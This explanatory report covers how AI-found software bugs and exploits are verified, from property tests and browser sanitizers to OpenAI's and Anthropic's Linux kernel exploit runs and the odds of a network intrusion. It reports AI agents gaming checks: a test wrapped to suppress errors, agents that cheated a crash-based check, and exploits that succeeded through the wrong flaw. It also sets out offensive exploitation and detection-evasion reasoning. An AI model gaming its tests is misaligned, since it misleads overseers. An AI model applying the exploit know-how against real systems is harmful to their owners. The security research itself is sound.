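The list `["red", "blue"]` becomes `red,blue` and comes back unchanged. The check also finds two failures that nobody had to think of in advance. A list with the single word `"a,b"` comes back as two words, and the empty list comes back as a list that contains one empty word.

The test would also pass for every list if both functions returned their input unchanged, even though the program had encoded nothing. The reverse rule, that decoding a text and encoding the result returns the original text, is wrong for many formats. For example, a JSON file may contain extra spaces that disappear when a program reads it and writes it again, so testing that rule would produce a clear, repeatable failure from a correct program.

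In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 find the properties by itself. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, wrote Hypothesis tests and examined the failures before reporting them. The researchers instructed it to test only properties that were stated or implied, for example, by the code's documentation or by the way other code used it.

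It produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50, after excluding the fifth that a model had scored lowest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. The reports were hard to judge. The reviewers' first verdicts had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they had to discuss their differences. Stricter scoring by the model helped identify valid reports, and 18 of the 21 it gave full marks were valid.

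Each report cost $5.56 and 56% of the sampled reports were valid, so Maaz and colleagues put the cost of a valid bug at $9.93. The actual cost is probably higher, because the sample excluded the worst-scoring of the 984 reports, and the share of valid reports among all of them is probably lower than 56%. The estimate also leaves out the reviewers' time.

One of the real bugs was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, sometimes returned negative ones because of a rounding problem. To write the test, the agent only needed to know that the values must be positive. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers wrote the one that NumPy adopted.

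The agent could also make a test too weak. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a test that passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed this when it reviewed its work, and after it removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

Other properties the agent tested were false. One was that a function for calculating the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The function returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar, so the agent reported a bug. The maintainers replied that this behaviour was intended because calendar systems differ, though they agreed that it was confusing.

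### A browser rule turned into a check

Modern browsers run each website in a separate process so that an attacker who takes over one site's process can't read another site's data. A central process with more rights handles cookies, storage and navigation. It must track which process belongs to which site and refuse requests for another site's data. When it wrongly allows a request, the attacker receives the data through valid memory operations.

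In *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?*, Drescher, Klein and Johns (2026) turned this security rule into two checks. They set up an attacker's site and a victim's site, and stored a known text in the victim site's cookies and other data. Their *leak sanitizer* searches every message that enters the attacker's process for that text. Their *process sanitizer* labels each process with the first site it runs and raises an alarm if a page from another site later runs there. The second check is needed because two sites can share a process without any message carrying the text.

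A month of fuzzing found four security bugs in Chrome and Firefox, one of which was an instance of a problem Firefox's developers already knew about. The worst was in Firefox and let an attacker who had taken over one process load another site into it and control that site completely. The team received an $8,000 reward for finding this bug.

The checks raised no false alarms. The fuzzer writes the pages for both sites, so it is clear which site owns the secret, and a legitimate victim page never sends that secret to the attacker. The checks missed one of eight known bugs, a small sample. The missed bug leaked the clipboard's contents through a route that the leak sanitizer did not monitor.

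In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) recommends building such checks as small changes inside the program. Checking a browser's output would require a model of everything it should display, whereas a rule such as "this text must never enter that process" has to hold in every run. Drescher expects the approach to work for other complex programs.

### Paying once for the rule

All of these checks require someone to state a rule before automatic testing can begin. Drescher and colleagues first examined 1,328 bug reports, found 39 earlier failures of site isolation among them and studied what the attacks had in common. They also had to modify both browsers, but after that each further test page needed no human judgement.

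If a check takes *F* hours to build and review, and judging a report by hand takes *h* hours, the check starts to save time after about *F*/*h* reports. For an 80-hour check that replaces one-hour reviews, that is 80 reports. At one hour each, reviewing all 17,574 candidates from the Antiproof scan would take one person almost nine years. Shakevsky and colleagues instead put the manual work into a few checks and environments, each of which can be used for many candidates.

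The saving depends on how often testers can reuse the rule. ASan's rules apply to nearly every C program, and Jazzer's rule about commands to nearly every Java program, while the site-isolation rule applies only to the few browsers with this design. A property of one Python function may apply nowhere else, so a person has to review almost as many rules as reports. A model can write the rules cheaply, but Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most important bugs before reporting them to maintainers. The review took an average of one hour per bug, which surely cost more than the $5.56 for the agent's report.

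Rerunning a test doesn't expose a wrong rule, just as it doesn't expose a faulty harness, but correcting the rule once can remove many false alarms. In the first two sets of packages that Ni and colleagues tested, 677 of 746 accepted proofs (91%) were valid. A rule against using JavaScript's root object as an input would have excluded 34 of the invalid proofs and raised precision to 95%, if it rejected no valid ones.

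Making the correction requires someone who knows what the program should do. The Python agent reported a bug in `LookupDict`, part of a popular library for web requests, because it didn't behave like a dictionary, Python's standard type for looking up values by name. The name `LookupDict` and its place in the code suggested that it should. When a user raised the same issue in 2022, the maintainer answered that it was never meant to work like a dictionary.

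## Logic flaws, where no general tool sees a rule being broken

A web shop has a page for each invoice. A customer named Anna logs in, opens her latest invoice and notices that the page's address ends in `number=1041`. She changes the number to 1042, and the shop shows her an invoice that belongs to Ben, with his name, home address and purchases. The code behind the page could be this short:

```python
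def show_invoice(request):
    user = require_login(request)              # turns strangers away
    invoice = find_invoice(request["number"])  # looks it up by number
    return make_page(invoice)
```

The programmer checked that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice is the visitor's own. One more line before the last would fix it:

```python
    if invoice.owner != user: return not_found()
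```

No general check detects the missing line. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, so a sanitizer reports nothing. It doesn't crash, and it returns a well-formed page with a success status code. Coverage doesn't help either, because the requests for 1041 and 1042 run exactly the same code, so a fuzzer would discard the second one.

Once someone states the rule, testing it is easy. A tester creates two accounts, puts random text in an invoice of the first, logs in as the second and searches the replies for that text, much as with the planted markers described earlier. The rule could be:

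user *u* may open invoice *i* only if owner(*i*) = *u*

But this rule is wrong for most shops. The shop's accountant has to open everyone's invoices, so the test would raise a false alarm for that account. The tester can add an exception for accountants, but two customers may also buy for the same employer. One shop may want them to see each other's invoices, while another may have agreed with the employer to prevent this.

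Both shops could run identical code on identical data. A verifier that receives only the program and the request must give the same verdict for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Better engineering can't solve this, because the program doesn't contain the missing information. ASan avoids the problem because reading freed memory is a mistake in every program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls rules like the shop's "arbitrary" properties, because they belong to one program.

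### Intended features and documented flaws

Suppose the shop deliberately adds a button that creates an invoice link for the customer's bookkeeper. The link ends in a long random code that serves as a password, so anyone who has the link can open the invoice without logging in. An agent that searches for missing login checks would probably report this, and its PoC would open the invoice every time. Whether the report is right depends on what the shop decided to allow, and that decision may be recorded only in an old email. Keles observes that a tester always comes to a system from outside and doesn't understand it as well as its maintainer. An agent that has only the source code is in the same position.

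Even intended behaviour can be a security flaw. Carlini and colleagues list a case in Linux where the kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs one of its own memory addresses. This breaks a rule that another part of the system's security relies on, because a leaked address undoes the protection Linux gets from loading its kernel at a random location.

A flaw is even harder to detect when the documentation permits it. Suppose the shop's help page says that anyone who knows an invoice's number can open the invoice. A verifier that compares the program with its documentation would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the documented rule. But the shop numbers its invoices in order, so Anna can still guess the number of Ben's invoice and read his address.

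Curl's maintainers rejected three of Mythos Preview's five findings because the documentation already covered the behaviour. That is reasonable for a library, whose users are programmers who can read the documentation and add their own checks. Ben has probably never seen the shop's help page, and he could do nothing about the invoices even if he had. Documentation can therefore excuse a behaviour in one program but not in another, depending on who is harmed and whether they had a choice.

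### Losing the near-perfect check

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they lose the ability to validate a model's reports (near-)perfectly when the reports concern logic bugs, which they define as gaps between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. They explain that the program never takes an action that is easy to recognise as forbidden. Fuzzers can't easily detect these bugs for much the same reason.

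Mythos Preview nevertheless reported many logic flaws. In web applications, it found ways to become an administrator without logging in, to enter an account without its password or second login code, and to delete data remotely. In widely used cryptography libraries, it found mistakes that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. Carlini and colleagues gave no details of the web flaws because maintainers hadn't yet repaired any of them at the time of publication, so outsiders couldn't judge the findings.

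Carlini and colleagues also write that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. For example, it can recognise that a login function should admit only authorised users, even if the code contains a way around it. They give no error rate for this, and a login function is a favourable example because it has the same purpose in nearly all programs, while rules such as whether colleagues may see each other's invoices differ between programs.

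Some search tools exclude certain logic flaws. OpenAnt, by Korda and Evron, looks for outside input that reaches a dangerous operation without adequate checks. This covers some missing permission checks, but Korda and Evron exclude violations of a specification and complex errors across several components, because finding those requires reasoning about how the program should behave. In some fields, that would leave out most of the important vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that almost all the vulnerabilities it studied in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, came from logic bugs.

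### An experiment with 21 known bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested how well models can find logic bugs without a crash to guide them. The benchmark contained 21 bugs made public between 2016 and 2026. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the PNG library image-png, three from zstd and one from Brotli, both compression libraries.

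The researchers gave the model the source code from before the repair and withheld the patch. They tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview:

- In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code and looks for flaws.
- In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to prove in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules. A step that it can't prove may point to a bug.
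- In *assisted fuzzing*, the model writes checks for the program's rules, and a fuzzer searches for inputs that fail them.
- In *symbolic execution*, an engine runs the program with unknowns in place of actual input and calculates whether any values would break a rule.

Each method had three runs per bug, and a bug counted as found if any run succeeded. In each run, the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs, which the researchers scored only after the run ended. An input counted as a success if the versions before and after the repair returned different results for it. In the web shop, Anna's request for invoice 1042 would count as a success because the old version returns Ben's invoice and the repaired one returns "not found". Her request for 1041 would not count, since both versions return the same page.

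The researchers gave the model the broken rule in the informed trials, but in the blind trials it had to work out the rule from the code.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule, of 21 | Bugs found with the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports 13 bugs for symbolic execution with the rule. Pogorelec explains that the model found these 13 while reading the code for this method, but the engine confirmed only two. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an Imperial College London article on combining models with stricter tools, suggests a likely reason. Symbolic engines must track an enormous number of possible states in large programs, and they often fail on pointer arithmetic,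 outside libraries and complex file formats.

### Why the rule helped so much

When given the rule, Mythos 5 could nearly always produce an input that broke it, so much of the difficulty in the blind trials must have been in stating the rule. The fuzzer gained much less from having the rule, probably because a fuzzer can use a rule to check whether it has succeeded but not to construct the unusual input needed.

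The supplied rule explained how the program should behave, but it also narrowed the search, because SQLite has to obey many rules and the researchers told the model which one the code broke. Heelan's experiment with o3, described earlier, suggested that a narrower search can help by itself. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, presents a benchmark of nine bugs that several models can identify when told where to look and what to look for, and tests whether models can find them unaided. The researchers could separate the two effects in Anthropic's experiment by supplying fifty correct rules and leaving the model to discover which one the code breaks.

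Code review found three more bugs than informal proofs in the blind trials, but this doesn't establish whether it is the better method. Even if code review had found all eight of the bugs that the proofs found, plus three more, two equally good methods would produce that three-bug lead for code review by chance one time in eight.

In their scoring, the researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the broken rule, but a model with 1,000 inputs per run could sometimes succeed by luck. Luck probably explains few of the finds, since fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials. As with CyberGym, a difference between two versions can also come from an unrelated change in the later one.

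A more basic limit is that the scoring needed the patch. The maintainers expressed the rule in code when they wrote the patch, so a program that compares the patched and unpatched versions can apply their judgement. This let the experiment measure how well models find logic bugs, but nobody can use its verifier to search for new ones, because an undiscovered bug has no patch.

### Stronger models infer more of the rules

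The researchers also gave nine models the blind code-review task. Antipov and Pogorelec report results for these five:

| Model | Bugs found without the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 |

All the models received the same code and no rule, so the stronger ones must have worked out more of the rules, found them more quickly, or memorized the bugs. To test for memorization, the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the code. According to Antipov, newer models have memorized some of them. The rise from 1 to 15 therefore overstates the improvement in reasoning, though it is hard to say by how much.

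Bugs outside the benchmark are better evidence. The models and methods together found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the four projects. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, so a model might have remembered them too. Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers. A model is less likely to have remembered those, although it may have seen similar bugs elsewhere.

### New bugs in macOS, Linux, Rust and a security chip

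Anthropic separately searched current software using the two methods that had worked best, and found new flaws. Code review found one in a program that macOS's file manager uses for tasks requiring full administrator rights. Any local user could make the program change the owner of system files and then take control of the machine. Apple attributed the flaw to a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations happen to run, and fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6. Antipov notes that the newest hardware memory protections would not have stopped the attack.

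Code review also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. Caliptra checks firmware, the software built into a device, before the chip runs it. An attacker who already controlled another part of the chip could replace the firmware after the check but before it loaded. Both operations were legal, and the check was correct for the original firmware, but the chip would then run the replacement. The developers have fixed the flaw.

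Informal proofs revealed more than a hundred errors in the eBPF verifier, a component of Linux. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier must first reject any program that could access memory illegally. One error involved a rule about pointers that can't be null. The verifier applied this rule to 32-bit comparisons, which cover only half of a 64-bit address, so it accepted programs that could make a dangerous read. The mistake dated from 2020 and could give an ordinary user greater privileges. Kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes.

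The same method found several dozen errors in the compiler for the programming language Rust. The compiler should reject any program that could access memory illegally, unless the programmer marks the code as unsafe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler wrongly accepted. The program takes a reference to an element of an array, then discards the array while still working out the element's position, which leaves the reference pointing to freed memory. Users traced the error to a compiler version from April 2019, and it was still open on December 3, 2026, along with about 178 similar errors. Anthropic describes its Rust findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

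The Linux and Rust cases are easier to check than the invoice because their rule is written down and universal. Both components must reject programs that could access memory illegally. If a component accepts such a program, a tester can run it and watch for the illegal access. Miri, a checker for Rust, reports a use after free in the five-line example. These are logic flaws in the component, but they cause memory errors in the programs it approves. This may be one reason the two searches produced so many findings.

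People still had to review the results. Nicholas Carlini was testing the method on Rust but isn't a Rust expert, so he asked developers who know the language to check the example before he reported it. Faisal adds that a batch of other candidates is being held until it gets the same check, so that the Rust developers don't receive many poor reports.

### A model as the verifier

There is a good argument that another model can serve as a general verifier for logic flaws. A person judging a report about the web shop reads the code, considers what a shop would want and decides whether the behaviour is wrong. If a model can do the same with a similar error rate and at lower cost, it meets the definition of a verifier as well as the person does. The model doesn't have to be perfect, since human judgement isn't either. The two experts who reviewed the Python bug reports for Maaz and colleagues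 often disagreed at first.

Models can also review more thoroughly than a busy maintainer. In Korda and Evron's OpenAnt, the model that plays the attacker reviews every assessment, including those that judged the code safe, so it can correct false negatives as well as false positives. It has to try several attacks before clearing the code, because in early experiments a single line of reasoning often missed a real flaw.

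Several projects described earlier measured how often models accepted findings that people then rejected. All the figures are from 2026:

| What a model had accepted | Who checked it | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's findings rated high or critical | Mostly security firms | 165 of 1,752 (9%) |
| Crashes that FuzzAgent blamed on the library | The researchers | 26 of 128 (20%) |
| BMC-Agent's candidates after its realism audit | The researchers | 22 of 43 (51%) |
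| OSS Scanner's claimed vulnerabilities in curl | Curl's maintainers | 40 of 45 (89%) |

None of these projects measured logic flaws separately, and most had already removed some wrong candidates by running the program. The curl figure mainly reflects curl's policy on what counts as a vulnerability, since nearly all the rejected claims were real bugs.

The percentages also depend on how many wrong candidates reached the model. BMC-Agent's audit received 161 cases and passed 43, of which the researchers confirmed 21. If the audit rejected no real bugs, 140 of the 161 cases were wrong, and it accepted 22 of them, or about 16%. That rate is slightly worse than the weaker check's in the earlier example with 500 reports.

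A reviewer's false negatives, the real flaws it rejects, are harder to measure than its false positives, because someone would have to examine everything it rejected. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent research on similar models. The research found that models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible vulnerabilities in code that has already been repaired. Repaired code is therefore a useful test for false positives, although the repair may be incomplete.

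### Blind spots that finder and reviewer share

A second review removes many errors if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 false reports and a reviewer accepts 10% of them. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce the remaining 100 to 10 if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's.

Now suppose that 80 of the 1,000 reports come from a misunderstanding that the model repeats in every review, and that it accepts a random 2% of the others. The first review leaves about 98 false reports, nearly the same as before. A second review by the same model leaves about 80, as does every later one. OpenAnt's tests used the same model, Claude Opus 4, to find flaws and to play the attacker. The change of role may have removed some of the shared errors, but probably not those that come from misunderstanding the code.

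Shared blind spots also hide real flaws. If the finder thinks faulty code is correct, it writes no report, and a reviewer of reports never sees the code. Researchers at Imperial College London describe an example from Little CMS, a library that manages colours. One function checks that two descriptions of an image use the same colour model, which normally means they have the same number of colour channels. But the function also accepts a wildcard without comparing anything, so a crafted file can specify 13 channels where the library expects one. The program then reads past the end of a buffer much later, in a different part of the code. An agent that reads the check finds it convincing and marks the code as safe, and a second agent could easily make the same mistake.

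CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, deals with this by requiring the model to add an *assertion* to the program whenever it judges a piece of code to be safe. The assertion tests the rule behind that judgement and stops the program if the rule is false. For Little CMS, it checks that the two channel counts are equal. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail, favouring inputs that come closer to doing so, much as coverage-guided fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code. If the fuzzer succeeds, the model decides whether the code or the rule was wrong. The system found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which developers have fixed or confirmed 16.

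Written rules can also expose incomplete repairs. In gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite receivers, CODE-AUGUR had added an assertion that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of the array that stores them. To fix an overflow, the maintainers limited the number in one function, and the sanitizers stopped reporting errors. The assertion still failed, because about ten other parts of the program could set the number too high.

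Most of the rules that models write for CODE-AUGUR are simple limits of this kind, on sizes, ranges and types of data. If the model is wrong about what a component is for, its assertion will be wrong in the same way. In the web shop, a model might conclude that any logged-in customer may open any invoice, and so add an assertion that the visitor has logged in. A fuzzer could then request every invoice in the shop without violating that assertion, so it would not detect that Anna can read all of Ben's invoices.

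## Exploits and intrusions, where the check needs a copy of the target or the target itself

The web shop's rule about invoices applies to one program, but nearly every computer that several people share has the rule that an ordinary user must not be able to take full control of the machine. On Linux and similar systems, full control means acting as *root*, the administrator's account, which can read and change almost everything. An exploit that gives an ordinary user these rights is called a *local privilege escalation*, "local" because the attacker already has some limited access to the machine.

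Anyone who has a copy of the system can test such an exploit. The tester logs in as an ordinary user, runs the exploit and tries to read a newly planted secret in a file that only root may open. The result is a yes or no, and the tester doesn't need to understand how the exploit works.

The check also covers flaws that a sanitizer can't detect. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a language model to gain root access on Linux machines, a task that suits this kind of training because the test machine can confirm success. The weaknesses include reused passwords, unsafe administrator settings and files that a privileged program runs but an ordinary user can change. None of these involves an illegal memory access, but the model can still use them to become root. Some logic flaws therefore have a near-perfect check, provided they lead to an ability no ordinary user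 should have. Checking for root access wouldn't help with the web shop, because Anna can read Ben's invoice without becoming root.

Heelan writes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that large-scale automatic search needs an environment where an agent can work without human help and a fast, accurate verifier that needs no human help either, and that exploit development has both. Heelan gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to write exploits with various goals. One goal was to start another program, which QuickJS couldn't normally do. The verifier tried to make that program open a network connection, and the exploit had worked if the connection arrived.

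The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits in six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Claude Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the three other agents running at the same time. As the tasks became harder, Heelan could still get solutions by paying for more attempts, and the budget ran out while the models were still producing new ideas. But QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so the experiment didn't show that this approach would work on those engines.

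A private copy also makes it easy to recover from a failure. *Patch-to-PoC* ran Linux in virtual machines (simulated computers) that always started from the same saved state, so an agent that crashed the system could restart it. With the better of the two models, an average case cost about $4 and took 19 minutes, including failures. The researchers counted any kernel crash as a success, so they had to read the successful runs to find cases in which the agent had cheated. OpenAI later found a related weakness in the root check.

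### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

In January 2026, Heelan urged AI companies to spend a very large budget on hard targets such as the Linux kernel and to publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. OpenAI did this for Linux in October. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities for $1.2 million in model costs. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

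Different agents handled different stages of the work, as Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, explains. Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, gives the numbers for each stage:

| Stage | Basis for keeping a result | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | An agent's judgement | 5,034 sections |
| Looking for flaws | An agent's judgement | 2,308 candidates |
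| Reproducing them | A test program triggers the flaw in a virtual machine that detects memory errors | 1,724 |
| Exploiting them | An ordinary user becomes root | 1,169 exploits |
| Removing repeats | Each flaw counts once | 948 flaws |

The agents listed the candidates in 12 hours and reproduced 74.7% of them in another 30. The system lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm the remaining 584, so they may still be correct. Besides the root exploits, the agents produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks.

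Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the exploits had to work on a standard version of Linux with its usual protections turned on. A working exploit is therefore much more informative than a crash, because it shows what an attacker would gain, at least in the tested configuration.

The exact total was $1,213,430, or just under $1,280 for each distinct flaw. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives about the same cost per flaw. The total includes every candidate that led nowhere, but not the time of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. OpenAI compared the cost with past prizes for similar exploits at hacking competitions. At roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each, prizes for 948 exploits would come to between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The comparison roughly shows what such work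 used to be worth, though nobody would pay those prices for nearly a thousand exploits at once.

An earlier run in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run found almost six times as many flaws for 2.4 times the money, even though kernel developers had spent another three months fixing bugs. Most of the difference probably comes from the model. The larger budget must have contributed too, and OpenAI may have improved the rest of the system between the two runs.

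In an early run, OpenAI checked 200 successful attacks and found that 20 had reached root through a different flaw from the one the agent was meant to exploit. Root access proves that the machine has an exploitable flaw, but doesn't identify which one. Ding and Wu found the same mistake in CyberGym, where an input could pass by triggering the wrong bug. At that rate, roughly 117 of the 1,169 exploits would have belonged to another flaw. A harmless bug could then have appeared on the list as dangerous, while the flaw the agent used might have appeared under another name or not at all. OpenAI tightened the procedure after finding the problem.

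The check also accepted unfamiliar attacks. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside specialists it consulted. A reviewer reading the exploits might have rejected some of these as implausible, whereas a test machine only records whether the user became root.

The agents read 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. They chose the most promising code first, so the other 93% probably contains fewer exploitable flaws per line, but it would be surprising if it contained none. People reviewed the findings and proposed repairs before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. By the end of the ten-day study, 61 of the 948 flaws had been fixed in the main version of the kernel, some by developers working independently of OpenAI.

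### A clear check and no remote exploit

Claude Mythos Preview had attacked the same kernel in the spring, with mixed results. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to gain root as a local user. They also gave it a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

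Carlini and colleagues, who aren't kernel developers, spent several days studying two of these exploits and still expected to have misunderstood some details. But they were very confident that the exploits worked, because running them gave an ordinary user root access.

Mythos Preview also found flaws in Linux that an attacker can trigger over a network, but it failed to turn any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans of the code. A test would have been easy to set up, with one machine attacking another, so the lack of a verifier can't explain the failure. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to the kernel's several layers of defence. Remote attacks are probably also harder than local ones, because an attacker who can run programs on the machine can prepare and observe much more than one who can only send it messages.

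In terms of the earlier formula, *p* was too small for the number of attempts. We can't estimate *p* from the thousands of scans, because most of that effort went into searching for flaws rather than repeatedly trying to exploit one. We can't estimate it from OpenAI's 948 exploits either, because they all start from an account on the machine.

Mythos Preview did succeed remotely on FreeBSD, another operating system. Within several hours it found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the machine. FreeBSD's usual protections did not apply to that code. Carlini and colleagues might have assumed from reading the source that they did, and dismissed the flaw as unexploitable. The working exploit proved that the flaw was exploitable, which is a good reason for defenders to build exploits too.

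Firefox provides a cleaner comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 would have needed about ninety times as many attempts to achieve the same number of successes.

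### What a check on an intrusion would have to cover

The sender of the oversized picture, from the beginning of this subject, now wants one particular company's customer database. On a private copy of the mail program, the exploit works every time. To complete the intrusion, the sender also has to get several other things right:

| What has to go right | What a private copy can show | What stays unknown |
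|---|---|---|
| The exploit works on the employee's computer | Whether it works on one version with one set of settings | Which version and settings the company uses |
| A stolen password opens the next computer | How the login works | Whether the password is still valid that day |
| Nobody notices | Whether a common security product raises an alarm | What the company's staff watch and how they react |
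| The customer database leaves the company | Whether copying a database works | Whether the copied records are genuine and complete |

The rows also depend on one another. If the exploit crashes the mail program, the employee may call the IT department, which may then change the passwords the sender planned to use. Defenders can react like this at any point, and a copy of the software doesn't include their reactions. Reaching the database may also be the last of many steps, days after the first picture arrived, so a single attempt can take days to judge.

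In their November 2026 survey, Lbath and colleagues count a working exploit as proof that a vulnerability is real, but leave out what an attacker does with it afterwards, such as an intrusion. They also exclude social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and network configuration, explaining that there is "no comparable check of correctness". They may mean this reason to apply only to the last two, but it fits intrusions just as well. A survey that rates systems by their share of correct results needs a way to tell which results are correct.

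### When one failure can end the search

The argument for repeated attempts assumed that a failed attempt uses only computing resources, and this assumption fails most clearly in an intrusion. Heelan points out that a wrong action inside someone else's network can permanently end the search, because the defenders detect the agent, remove it and perhaps uncover the whole operation. An agent can search for an exploit in private for a month and then use the finished result once, but some of the search for a way through the network has to take place in the real network.

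A small change to the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, exposes the attacker with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker keeps trying until one of the first two happens. Neutral attempts don't affect the outcome, so

P(success before exposure) = *p* / (*p* + *d*)

On a private copy, *d* is zero and the result is 1, so enough attempts will always succeed. With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, the result is 1/11, or about 9%, even with unlimited computing. In the earlier example, 3,000 attempts at the same *p* gave a 95% chance of success.

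Extra attempts also can no longer make up for less skill. Halving *p* now lowers the final chance from 9% to about 5%, instead of just doubling the number of attempts needed, and more attempts on the same company can't raise it again. The attacker has to improve *p* or reduce *d*. Making exposure ten times less likely, for example, would raise the chance from 9% to 50%. Both improvements require skill or good information about the target.

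The argument also holds only where the attacker can see whether an attempt succeeded. A login visibly works or fails. But the attacker sees the same thing whether nobody has noticed an intrusion or defenders have noticed it and are quietly watching to find out what the attacker wants, so an agent can't learn to stay undetected by trial and error.

A long quiet period is at least weak evidence of success, but how weak depends on the defenders. Suppose defenders who have detected an intruder act on the first day in 20% of cases. Ignoring unrelated interruptions, that day is certain to be quiet if nobody has noticed the intruder, and 80% likely to be quiet if somebody has. By the earlier formula for odds, a quiet day multiplies the odds that the intruder is undetected by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. By comparison, an alarm from a sanitizer can multiply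 the odds that a bug report is true by hundreds.

It may be hard to confirm even that an intrusion has reached its goal. Some companies plant false records so that they can recognise a theft. Stealing a database full of these records looks like a success, and the attacker may discover that it was a false positive only when trying to use them.

Finally, a step in an intrusion may succeed only temporarily, whereas a PoC keeps working on the same version of the software. A password stops working when the employee changes it, and an open route into the network closes when an administrator installs an update. An attacker who has completed nine of ten steps may have to start again because the second no longer works.

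The only premises that still hold are that each attempt has some chance of success and that attempts can differ from one another. These two were not enough without the others.

### What attackers can still learn

A live target provides feedback on many of the individual steps in an attack. An attacker who tries a password learns at once whether it works, and one who gains access to a computer can see which programs it runs. An agent can use this feedback much as it uses coverage when it searches for a crash. However, the feedback doesn't measure the risk of detection, and collecting it can increase that risk, since each failed login may leave an entry in a log.

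A stronger objection is that many attackers don't need to break into a particular company. A criminal who wants ransom money can move on to another target after a failure. If the chance of success at each company is 1/11, as in the calculation above, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries 25 companies has a 91% chance of getting into at least one. A less skilled attacker with half the *p* would need to try about 49 for the same chance. Attackers can therefore make up for less skill by trying more companies, especially weakly defended ones, where *d* is low and *p* is high.

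But the outcomes won't be fully independent. If one company detects the attack and identifies the flaw behind it, the software's developers can release a fix, which lowers the chance of success at every company that installs it. Failures can also lead the police to the attacker. The objection applies much more to crime than to espionage, because a spy who needs the secrets of one ministry gains nothing from other targets.

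Attackers can also rehearse on a replica. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network for testing models. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

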